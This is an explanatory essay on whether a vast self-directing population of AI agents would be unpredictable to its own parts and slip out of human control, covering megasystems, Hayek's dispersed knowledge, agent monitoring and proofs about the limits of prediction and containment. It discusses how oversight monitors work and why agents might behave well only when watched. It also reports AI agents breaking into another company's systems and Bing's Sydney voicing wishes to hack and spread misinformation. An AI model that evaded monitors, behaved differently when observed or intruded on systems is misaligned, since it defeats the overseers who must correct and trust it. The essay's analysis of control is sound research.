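# Would a large, self-directing AI civilisation be unpredictable to its own parts, and would humans lose control of it?

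## The claim and the argument behind it

An AI agent is an AI model that is given a task and tools and can take many steps without a human approving each one. Some companies already run thousands of agents, mainly to write software and do research, and the agents increasingly pass work and messages to one another. Several writers on catastrophic risk think that a vast population of agents could grow into a system that runs its own affairs and behaves in ways none of its members can foresee. They think humans would then be unable to steer it, even if the AIs inside it were honest and did their best to help.

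The claim combines one about prediction with one about control, and either could be true without the other. A sailor can reach port without being able to predict the gusts, while a prisoner can predict every hour of the coming week and change almost none of it. So evidence that nobody can foresee what a large group of agents will do is not by itself evidence that nobody can control the group.

### How it differs from the fear of a hostile superintelligence

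The more familiar worry about advanced AI concerns one hostile superintelligence, or a handful of them. The research group AI Impacts breaks what appears to be the most discussed extinction scenario into steps. First, developers build AI systems that have goals and surpass humans at many valuable tasks, including making strategic decisions. The systems then use that advantage to take control of the future. Because their goals differ from human goals, they bring about a future humans would not have chosen.

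Speakers in the public debate reason in much the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks their arguments into chains of reasoning, lists 14 chains from 12 speakers that end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. Another six chains, from four speakers, are about the gap in intelligence: an entity far cleverer than people can model and predict them, and can therefore exploit them. The argument about populations differs in that neither the AIs nor people can predict what the whole population will do. Every agent may be well-behaved, with no wish to escape oversight and no great advantage in intelligence, and still be as unable to predict the whole as the people outside.

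This affects how one would look for the danger. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) assesses an AI system on motivation, capability and weak control, a combination drawn from psychological and criminological theories of harmful conduct. The method suits a system that might try to escape its constraints, but it could give reassuring results for ten thousand agents tested one at a time without showing what they would do together. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that discussions of losing control of AI typically concern takeover by capable, misaligned systems. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that enough disruption can make people lose it without any AI gaining it.

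An older example does not require advanced AI. A World Economic Forum article (2017) imagined a driverless car that had learned to drive in Germany meeting Italian-trained cars at a crossing in Italy. Even if each car behaved exactly as its training intended, nobody would know beforehand whether they would all get across safely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that a system can behave badly even when its components behave well, so assessors have to judge the effects at the level of the whole system.

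### What would count as an AI civilisation

*AI civilisation* here means a large population of AI agents that deal mostly with one another, maintain and extend their own system, and set much of its direction, which makes the system self-directing. If people stopped sending instructions, a self-directing system would keep choosing and assigning projects, and would keep repairing and enlarging the machinery it runs on, whereas an automated system would finish its queued tasks and stop.

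Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, allow an agent to receive a high-level goal from its user, so long as the agents themselves do most of the deciding. They therefore rule out the trading programs on financial exchanges, which interact at great scale and for profit but carry out strategies that people wrote. Any society there is made up of trading firms. They also rule out the chatbots that serve billions of users, because the chatbots have no lasting dealings with one another.

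Their term, "AI agent society", is narrower than "AI civilisation" in one respect, because each member must have an objective that it could pursue against the others and against the system. By that standard, a planner, a coder and a reviewer that all work on one program are not a society. An AI civilisation could consist entirely of such teams, as long as it chose for itself which programs to write.

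No large, self-directing AI civilisation exists in 2026. Lee and colleagues say that there is no valid AI agent society yet, and Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no software agents set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. Even the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a test that people had set them.

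In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released figures on its use of AI in research and development. In August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised. None of the measured work reached the top level of the scale, at which an AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved.

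Inc. Russia, reporting on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, puts the total working hours of Anthropic's agents at six times those of the staff by August, but 80% of the time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a human to reply. If the staff stopped answering, much of that work would soon halt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. It also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by an Anthropic co-founder in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is therefore about a possible future system, and applying evidence from today's agents to it requires extrapolation.

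### What "unpredictable" means

A *part* of such a system is anything inside it that can form expectations about it, whether one agent, a group of agents, or an overseer running within it. *Opacity to the parts* means that no part can predict the behaviour of the whole well enough to act on the prediction. A system can be hard for its parts to predict but fairly transparent to an outside observer, or the reverse.

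The level of detail matters too, because a forecaster may get every particular wrong and still get the overall outcome right. People who fear a hostile superintelligence, for example, think that nobody can predict the precise course of events once such a system has escaped human control, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports, yet they tend to forecast that the outcome will be the destruction of human civilisation.

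A prediction can be impossible in principle or merely out of reach in practice, and what the philosopher Mark Bedau called weak emergence is hard to place in either category. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, described it as an "innocent" form of emergence that scientists who study complex systems could accept. As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* restates the idea, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's initial state and dynamics only by simulation. Such a state still follows entirely from the system's parts and their interactions.

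Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rule is simple, but for many starting patterns the only practical way to learn what they turn into is to run the game.

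Some philosophers object that underivability concerns only what people can know, not the world itself, which is less than Bedau wanted. This does little harm to the argument about AI populations, which is about what agents and people can know. The definition's exception for simulation matters more. Someone outside the system, with a good enough copy of it and a fast enough computer, could foresee weakly emergent behaviour by simulating it in advance. Weak emergence therefore does not make behaviour unpredictable in principle, and it does not by itself put outsiders in the same position as the parts.

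Three ordinary cases show that one of these senses can apply without the others. A litre of air holds roughly 10²² molecules. Nobody can follow their individual paths, though classical mechanics would allow it in principle, but anyone can predict the pressure from the temperature with a textbook formula. The molecules have no expectations, so they are not parts in the sense above, and the question of whether the gas is opaque to them does not arise.

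The pressure is so steady for a reason that may not carry over to agents. If N quantities each have variance σ², and every pair of them has correlation ρ, then the variance of their average is

σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

Molecules in a gas move almost independently, so ρ is close to zero and the standard deviation of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For 10²² molecules, it is a hundred-billionth of the standard deviation for one molecule. But with a correlation of only 0.1, it never falls below about 0.32σ, however large the population grows. Agents that run on the same model or read the same messages are likely to make correlated choices, so adding more of them does not necessarily make the total easier to forecast.

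An ant colony is harder to classify. Ants lay scent as they walk and prefer the paths that smell strongest. If a colony has a short and a long route to food, an entomologist can predict that most of the ants will end up on the short one, because the ants that take it return sooner and so mark it sooner. The ants themselves surely cannot predict this. But if the two routes are equally long, the colony will usually still settle on one of them, since a small chance lead in scent draws more ants, which lay more scent. This feedback makes even the colony's overall behaviour unpredictable in practice, because the entomologist cannot tell in advance which route the ants will settle on.

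Members of a company have many accurate expectations about what the company will do. Staff know when payday is, and some know roughly what the next quarter's sales will be. Laws against insider dealing exist because employees can often predict a company's results better than outside investors can, so being part of a system sometimes makes it easier to predict. Budgets, contracts and job descriptions also help with prediction because they give people reason to do what others expect of them. Employees are much worse at predicting consequences that nobody planned, such as how a new product will affect public life once a billion people use it.

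An AI civilisation would be more like the company than the gas or the ants, because its parts could form expectations, share them and make rules to keep one another predictable. Those methods might not be enough for a population of that size and speed, but the number of agents alone can't show whether they would be.

### The argument in five steps

No single author supplies the whole of the following argument. It is a reconstruction that joins claims several of them make separately.

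1. A vast population of AI agents comes to run its own affairs.
2. No part of the system can predict what the whole will do.
3. What no part can predict, no part can reliably steer.
4. Humans can act on the system only through its parts.
5. So humans cannot reliably steer the system.

The essay Keep The Future Human is a source for both the start and the end of the argument. It describes a world in which AI speeds up the failures of today's capitalist economies far beyond human control or regulation. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone, which is close to step 2. Step 2 is a stronger claim, though, because they propose studying the society as a whole, which assumes that somebody could learn to predict it at that level.

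The claim is also stronger in another way, because "no part" includes large groups of agents and even an overseer that can read every message in the system. National economies contain statistical offices and central banks that forecast the whole economy from inside with some success, and an AI civilisation might build something similar. One reason to doubt that it could is divided ownership. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "megasystem" for many separately owned AI services that come to behave as one larger system, and it is unclear who would have access to the whole of such a system.

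The argument also has to use "predict" in the same sense in steps 2 and 3. It would fail if step 2 established only ignorance of detail and step 3 assumed ignorance of outcomes. No agent will forecast every message that thousands of others are about to send, but that kind of ignorance is usually harmless. A railway manager can run the trains without knowing who will sit in which seat. Ignorance threatens control only if it concerns the large-scale outcomes that people care about and holds in practice, even if prediction is possible in principle.

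Step 3 is still open to a direct objection. A commenter discussing the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a capable planner asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather or who will open a window, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. But it depends on the heater reliably warming the room. If turning on the heater sometimes cooled the room, the measurements would be of no use. So step 3 probably depends on whether anybody could foresee the effects of their own interventions. A system could respond predictably to interventions even if its general course is unpredictable.

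Step 4 is the claim that people could steer the system only by giving instructions to agents or changing the rules that the agents follow. People own the power stations and the data centres, so they could also switch off the electricity, but that would stop the system rather than steer it. A society that had come to depend on the agents' work might also find a shutdown too harmful.

The conclusion in step 5 also does not follow without a further assumption, that humans would not only act through the parts but also see the system mostly through them, and so would know no more than the parts can tell them. Otherwise, humans might still steer the whole by acting only through its parts, if they could forecast it better than the parts do. A beekeeper can manage a colony that no bee understands because the beekeeper can predict things that the bees cannot.

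Present-day companies show signs of this. In a study of its staff, Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half of the working day to read everything their agents produce, according to Inc. Russia. The company relies on automated monitors instead. One of them reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human, Mint reports. This uses people's time efficiently if the monitors pick the right 50, but it also means that people know about the 30,000 agents largely through what other software has selected for them.

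### Corporations and states as a precedent

The computer scientist Danny Hillis thinks that systems outside anyone's control already exist, and that people work in them. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) describes corporations and nation states as artificial entities that people construct to serve human purposes. But a corporation does not end up serving exactly its founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and none of them controls it. Nobody at Facebook, for example, decided to help conspiracy theorists organise, but its business model had that effect. Hillis explains this with the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. As Hillis states it, a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls. No individual has as many states as a large corporation, not even its chief executive or a head of state trying to regulate it. This argument reaches the conclusion of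 step 3 without relying on prediction. Hillis adds that people have trouble noticing such entities because they picture artificial intelligence as a Golem, the man-made creature of Jewish legend, and so watch for a single being.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who took part in the same discussion, accepted that industrial societies had produced agents larger than any individual. But she pointed out that people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents over the same period, and she saw no reason in principle why the goals of corporations had to conflict with those of individuals. Hillis replied that the issue was the balance of power. He said humans had some power to influence these organisations, but technology had lately helped large corporations coordinate and gather resources more than it had helped individuals influence them.

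So the precedent supports a weaker claim than step 5, since by Hillis's own account people have kept some influence over entities that none of them controls. Part of that influence came from employees, who could once decline to apply a company policy that made no sense or was unkind. Hillis observes that this is getting harder as companies write their policies into software. In an AI civilisation nearly all the staff would be software, so people would have to find another way to exert that influence or build agents that are willing to refuse such policies.

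## Why no part would hold the whole picture

Step 2 of the argument is that no part of an AI civilisation could predict what the whole would do. One reason is that no part would have the necessary facts. Each agent would know about its own task and the messages it had received, and would depend on other agents for information about everything else. Susan Schneider has made a similar argument about AI services that belong to rival owners, and economists have debated a similar claim about markets since the 1940s.

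### The megasystem control problem

Schneider and Kyle Kilian raised the Megasystem Control Problem in a Wall Street Journal article in 2023, and Schneider develops it further in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). The problem is how to control the combined behaviour of many AI services built by different organisations, whereas the traditional control problem is how to control one AI system that is cleverer than people.

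The argument starts from competition between companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, and between states, that build rival services. Each works on the safety of its own products, but nobody is responsible for making sure that one company's AI behaves well when it interacts with another's. Competitors may even design their services to work against each other. Schneider contrasts this with a "proprietary" megasystem such as Alphabet's search, email, maps and documents, which share data and models but have their goals set by a single company. The problem is worse for what she calls a hybrid megasystem, which forms from the services of several owners.

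The second premise is that the services will interact in ways that nobody designed, partly because some users will try to subvert them. Schneider calls the results weakly emergent in the philosopher David Chalmers's sense, meaning that facts about the whole are *unexpected* given the principles that govern the parts. This is a weaker condition than Bedau's, which requires that nobody could derive the behaviour except by simulation. The premise therefore gives a reason to expect surprises from a megasystem, but it doesn't rule out that somebody could learn from experience to foresee them.

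The third premise is that no company or government has the capacity or authority to control a hybrid megasystem. Microsoft can retrain its own chatbot but not Google's. Schneider compares a company that studies only its own model to someone trying to explain a flock by looking at a single bird. The premise seems more plausible for companies than for governments, which can require firms in their own territory, but not abroad, to disclose what their systems do. A lack of authority also limits prediction, because an organisation that can't demand a competitor's records has to forecast without them.

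Most of Schneider's evidence concerns single models or small experiments. In one experiment, two teams of OpenAI's AI agents played hide-and-seek and began stockpiling objects from their surroundings to gain an advantage. This is some evidence that competition can lead agents to strategies their developers did not plan. But OpenAI ran both teams and could watch every game, so the experiment lacked the divided ownership that her argument depends on. She also cites Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times reporter in February 2023 that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation. Sydney was a single model, and Schneider notes that such behaviour became less common after companies adjusted their models. The episode shows that a developer can fail to foresee what its product will do but can still correct it afterwards.

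The rest of Schneider's case is mostly analogy with flocks, ant colonies and economies. The economy analogy helps her least because, as she points out, people, unlike ants, can form theories about the systems they belong to. No one person fully understands macroeconomics, but groups of people know a good deal about it. She claims that a megasystem on the scale of a "global brain" is likely within five to ten years, not that one already exists.

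Schneider also discusses "dissolvence", the loss of freedom when parts form a larger whole. A cell in an animal's body, for example, can do fewer things than it could on its own. She thinks dissolvence makes complex systems harder to understand. But it might make them easier to predict, because a forecaster has fewer possibilities to consider when the parts have fewer options.

### Where a network ends

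Schneider describes a further difficulty, which she calls the *network identification problem*. Ordinary users and even specialists may be unable to tell where the information network they belong to begins and ends. Suppose two companies' AI assistants use the same calendar app, one to book meetings and the other to work out when people will be travelling. The app is part of both networks, and neither company sees what the other does with the data. An agent inside the app may not know that it serves two networks, let alone what else belongs to them.

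Some components may also be secret. Schneider suspects governments have reason to build "shadow megasystems", which would combine data from public services with their own sensors and computers. She says she can't tell whether any exist or how capable they might be. If any do exist, a researcher who mapped every public connection would still have an incomplete map without knowing it.

This is a problem for prediction because a forecaster has to know what to collect data about. But perfect boundaries are rarely necessary. Ecologists can forecast a lake's fish stock even though birds, streams and anglers connect the lake to everything around it, because most of those connections have little effect on the number of fish. The danger is missing a component with a large effect, such as a trading service that thousands of agents consult but none lists as part of its network.

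### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the classic argument that nobody can bring together all the knowledge a society uses. He was arguing against central planning. He granted that a planner could appoint suitable experts to supply scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty space on tramp steamers. The shipper's knowledge is out of date almost at once, and official statistics can't convey it because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

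A market can use such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a supply has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people who use tin economise. Others switch to substitutes, which raises demand for those too. Hardly any of these people know why tin is scarce, and they don't need to.

Hayek asked how a society can make good use of scattered knowledge, which is a different question from whether anyone can forecast the result. His answer partly supports step 2, since he says that no member of the market surveys the whole field. But it also shows that a market can be orderly even when no one in it understands the whole. The users of tin all adjust in the right direction without understanding the system that guides them.

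He also noticed that economic totals are much steadier than the details beneath them. He thought this was because people constantly adjust, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. He rejected the usual statistical explanation, that random changes cancel out, because he thought an economy has too few elements for that. The total output of AI agents could also be fairly predictable, even with correlated errors, if the agents reliably made up for one another's failures. They would need some signal of when to step in, as prices provide in a market.

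In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) says that scientists can sometimes replace facts about individual elements with statistics about how often each property occurs. This does not work for a market, because the outcome also depends on how the elements connect. A forecast of specific events would need full information about every element. His example is a ball game between players of about equal skill, where a forecaster would need to know such things as each player's state of attention.

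Without those facts, Hayek thought, economists can make only "pattern predictions" about the general features of the order that will form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the example that increasing the money supply raises prices, other things equal. So his argument supports ignorance of details much better than ignorance of outcomes, which step 2 needs. Still, a pattern may be too general to act on. An overseer might know that agents tend to crowd into profitable work without knowing whether they will overload a particular power grid next month.

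Hayek also saw the limit as a practical one. In 1945 he called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the market's solution. In 1974 he said that the real difficulty was finding out the particular facts, and that once somebody had them, computers could easily derive the predictions. His argument therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to collect what people know, and that difficulty may be very different for AI agents.

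### Patchwork AGI

Google DeepMind researchers have applied similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any task that humans routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general intelligence by itself. Most safety research assumes instead that a developer will build AGI as a single system.

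Their example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. Agent A receives the assignment and asks Agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results. A large enough network of agents with different skills might cover the whole range of human tasks this way.

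Tomašev and colleagues say the economic case for this future comes from scarcity and dispersed knowledge, but the reasoning they give is mostly about cost. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper, specialised agents and software that sends each task to the right one. This is a good reason to expect many different agents, but it does not show that nobody could gather what the agents know.

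The patchwork idea supports step 2 more directly on detection. A developer can test a single model for dangerous abilities, but a network might acquire an ability that nobody has tested for. This could happen gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues think that people might not recognise a patchwork AGI straight away. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

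However, a group can do more than any one member could while at least one member still understands roughly what the group is doing. Agent A does not know what the trends will be, but it assigned the work and can predict that the result will be a financial report. A patchwork with no coordinator, which Tomašev and colleagues also consider possible, is more worrying. Its agents would find one another through directories or buy one another's skills, and perhaps none of them would know even the outline of the work.

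They are fairly optimistic about governing such a system because messages and payments between agents pass through channels that people can design and monitor, while the reasoning inside one large model is hard to inspect. If they are right, spreading intelligence over many agents could make some of it easier to see.

### Counting the links

The number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of agents. A population of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Roughly 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's internal platform in August 2026, and a population of that size forms about 450 million pairs. An overseer that spent one second on each pair would need about eight days for the smaller group and 14 years for the larger. There are even more possible groups of three, about 287 million among 1,200 agents and 4.5 trillion among 30,000.

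These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect, because most pairs may never interact. If each of the 30,000 agents dealt regularly with 20 others, there would be only 300,000 active links. A large number of pairs also doesn't make a system unpredictable by itself, as the litre of air shows. The count matters more when individual links can change the outcome and nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

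A central hub can also avoid most of the links. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) points out that n local units need only n connections to a hub, compared with n(n − 1) connections between the units, which counts each pair twice. Counting each pair once, 30,000 agents would need 450 million links without a hub and 30,000 with one. The hub would still have to make sense of everything that arrived through them.

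### Why AI agents are not like traders

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the hub as part of a broader challenge to Hayek. They argue that AI can turn local knowledge, once stuck in people's heads, into data that a headquarters can store, copy and combine very cheaply. AI also lets the headquarters process much more of it.

Retailers were already centralising decisions with simpler technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Shopkeepers once knew better than distant executives what local customers wanted, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think sales data and machine learning can reverse this advantage.

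The challenge is even more serious for a population of AI agents. Hayek's shipper might be unable to explain how he knows which steamer will have room, and no planner could copy him. But an AI agent's operator can record every message it receives, every tool it uses and everything it writes. The operator can also start another copy of the model, give it the same inputs and see what it does. The copy might respond differently, since a language model's output is usually partly random, but repeated runs would show how often each response occurs. Agents can also write what they learn to a shared memory, where any other agent can look it up.

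The claim that no part could *obtain* the facts looks weak for AI agents that belong to one owner, because an overseer could consult their original records. Some writers think Hayek's argument still holds. According to Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, his view implies that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with the true nature of dispersed information, because such information "cannot enter into statistics". But an overseer would not have to rely on statistics, since the original records would include the details a statistician would have lumped together.

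Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see limits to centralisation. Signals take time to travel, so a local agent has an advantage over a distant one when milliseconds matter. Nobody can anticipate every situation, and machines may create more situations to anticipate. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. If they are right, an AI civilisation might hold much more knowledge centrally than a human economy of the same size.

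### Why the records might not be enough

The challenge is much weaker for separately owned systems. A company has commercial reasons to keep its agents' records from competitors, and privacy law may forbid it to share some of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list competition and data protection rules among the possible barriers to centralisation. Tomašev and colleagues propose shared information hubs for tracking vulnerabilities and incidents, open only to approved human overseers and monitoring systems. These might help a lot if the main owners joined. The network identification problem would remain, because the people running a hub would have to know whose records were missing.

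Laws and incentives create this obstacle, so changing them could remove it. Governments could require companies to pool records, or a few companies could come to own most of the agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. That would weaken Schneider's premise about rival owners, but it would also give the remaining owners more power.

Single ownership does not guarantee that anyone understands the system either. Bowles (2022) observes in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge* that the owners and managers of firms face the same information problems that Hayek saw in central planning. For example, a worker knows how hard she worked, but her employer does not. Logs would reduce this problem for AI agents, but someone or something would still have to interpret them.

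Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model shows how much this could matter. It compares central ownership of a firm's assets with ownership by N local managers, when headquarters can process information about only K of the assets. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value the manager could get without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

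λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose N is large and α is one half. If headquarters can process everything, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by a little over 1.5. If it can process only a tenth, the multiplier has to be about 15. The model is about who should own things rather than who can predict them, but it treats access to information and the ability to process it as separate requirements. An overseer could have access to the information and still be unable to process it.

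The volume of records could easily exceed what one agent can read at once. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the longest inputs that models could consider in 2025 were about a million tokens, or a couple of thousand pages. If 30,000 agents each wrote 10,000 tokens an hour, they would produce 300 times that much every hour. An overseer could divide the reading among copies of itself and have them write summaries, but each summary would have to leave out differences that seemed unimportant. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics. The overseer would go back to the full record only if something in the summary gave it a reason to look.

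Most agents would probably see even less than the overseer, partly by design. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding from agents how the monitoring system works, including the exact conditions that would trigger an intervention, so that agents can't behave well only where they know someone is checking. A well-run AI civilisation might therefore keep most of its parts ignorant of how the whole is governed. Step 2 also applies to the overseer, though.

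Even an overseer that had read everything would know only what the agents had done so far. It could test copies of an agent to learn how that agent tends to respond to a given message, but this wouldn't show which messages the other agents are about to send. Nobody has equations for predicting the behaviour of a large population of AI agents. Hayek thought that computers could easily turn facts into predictions once somebody had collected them, but he was thinking of economic theories that already had equations and lacked only the numbers.

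## Whether any part could compute what the whole will do

An overseer that had collected every fact about an AI civilisation, down to each agent's code and memory, would still have to work out what followed from those facts. So step 2 could hold even if the records were complete. Several philosophers and scientists have argued, some with proofs, that nothing inside a system can forecast everything the system will do. But their results are about complete and infallible forecasts, and steering a system takes much less. Nobody has a general proof of whether a part could make good approximate forecasts of the outcomes people care about.

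### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose an overseer has to forecast at 11 o'clock whether an agent will choose option 0 or option 1 at noon. The overseer posts its forecast where the agent can read it. The agent's program makes it choose the other option, so whichever forecast the overseer posts will be wrong.

Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Cantor changed the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on down the diagonal, to get a sequence that differed from every one on the list. The contrary agent likewise acts differently from whatever prediction the overseer posts.

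More knowledge does not help the overseer. It may know the agent's program perfectly, and so know that whichever forecast it gives will be wrong. A faster computer does not help either, because the forecast is due an hour before the choice and the agent needs only a moment to read it. The agent doesn't have to be clever or have free will, since one line of code is enough to make it do the opposite of the forecast.

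None of this makes the agent's choice random. Suppose the overseer posts 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Anyone who knows this can predict that the overseer will post 0 and the agent will choose 1. The overseer can privately predict this too, but if it posts 1, the agent will choose 0. An outsider who posted forecasts for the agent to read would have the same problem. The problem arises because the forecast reaches the agent, which is more likely, but not certain, when the forecaster is part of the same system.

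Keeping the forecast secret does not always solve the problem. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent that has the same information and computing power as the forecaster, and so can work out the forecast for itself and do the opposite. People rarely know that much about whoever is forecasting their behaviour, but AI agents might, if they ran on the same model as the overseer and could read the same records. This would be harder for the agents if the overseer had data they could not see.

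### Proofs about observers inside a system

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even under classical physics, the future can't be fully predicted from within. According to Takács, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In Popper's version, a calculating machine can't answer every question about its own future.

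Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a different argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of your brain and deduces from it that you will choose tea. Believing the description would change your brain, so the description would no longer be accurate. The scientist could instead write a description that would become accurate if you believed it, but it would then be inaccurate if you did not. MacKay concluded that no forecast of your choice is one you would be right to accept and wrong to reject. This holds even if you aren't trying to be contrary. But the argument applies only to forecasts you are told, and an onlooker who kept the forecast from you could still be right.

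*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's present states, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. For example, if a digital system has 13 bits of memory and 10 of them belong to its overseer, the whole system has 8,192 possible states and the overseer has only 1,024, so each state of the overseer is compatible with eight states of the whole. The overseer can still record any summary that fits in its memory, such as the number of agents at work, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from knowing large-scale facts.

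*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) contains the most general of these results. Wolpert describes a forecaster by two functions of the universe's complete history *u*. The setup X(*u*) is how the forecaster is prepared, including its data and the question it must answer. The conclusion Y(*u*) is its answer, yes or no. The forecaster can *infer* a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

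For every forecaster, Wolpert can construct a quantity that it cannot infer. The construction starts with all the states the world could be in at 11 o'clock with the forecaster answering yes. The laws of physics determine what each of them will have become by noon, and the forecaster is asked whether the world at noon will be *outside* the set of these noon states. If it answers yes, the world will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the world will be outside (assuming that different states never evolve into the same one), so both answers are wrong. No agent has to read or react to the forecast. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power, and it works even if somebody loads the correct answer into the forecaster beforehand.

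This matters for step 2 because a "part" can be a large group. A civilisation might try to cover each forecaster's blind spot with another forecaster and appoint a coordinator to choose among them. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows why this fails. The whole team, including the coordinator, can be treated as a single forecaster, and it is then possible to construct a new question that it cannot answer correctly.

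Wolpert also proves that two forecasters can't both infer each other's conclusions if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose two companies each run an overseer, one called Alice and the other Bob. Somebody asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if the two answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong, however much computing power they have. In a larger set of independent overseers, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others. An AI civilisation could have a chief overseer that foresaw what every other overseer would conclude, but the others couldn't foresee its conclusions, and it couldn't infer its own.

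These theorems show that no forecaster can be guaranteed to be right about everything. A forecaster that fails on a contrived question about its own answer could still be right about electricity use for the next hundred years. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about a particular set of questions. He also proves that for any single quantity that can vary, some forecaster could infer it. The proof doesn't show that anybody could build that forecaster, which in his framework is only a pair of mathematical functions. But the logical limits don't make any particular large-scale outcome impossible for every part to predict.

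### The halting problem and the detection of harm

Computer science has its own version of the contrary agent. In the 1930s Alan Turing considered whether a checker could take any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program D that runs the checker on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker reports "stops" and stopping if it reports "loops". Either report would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program will stop the halting problem, and they describe it as *undecidable* because no program can answer every case of it correctly.

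Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021). They ask whether a checker could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Their proof has three steps.

1. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out some harmful action.
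2. The new program harms people if T stops, because only then does it reach the harmful action. If T never stops, it harms nobody.
3. A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to determine whether such a number exists. A checker that could classify the combined program would have to determine whether one exists.

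The argument also applies to properties other than harm. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide which programs have a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. They conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

The usual objection is that these theorems are about *all possible* programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) grants that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result, but "only for arbitrary programs". A checker can still be right about many programs if it can return "don't know" for the rest. An overseer could then refuse to run anything the checker had not cleared. The overseer would reject the program built around the search for an even number, but nobody would lose anything useful. Engineers already do something similar when they prove that train-scheduling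 software has the properties they want.

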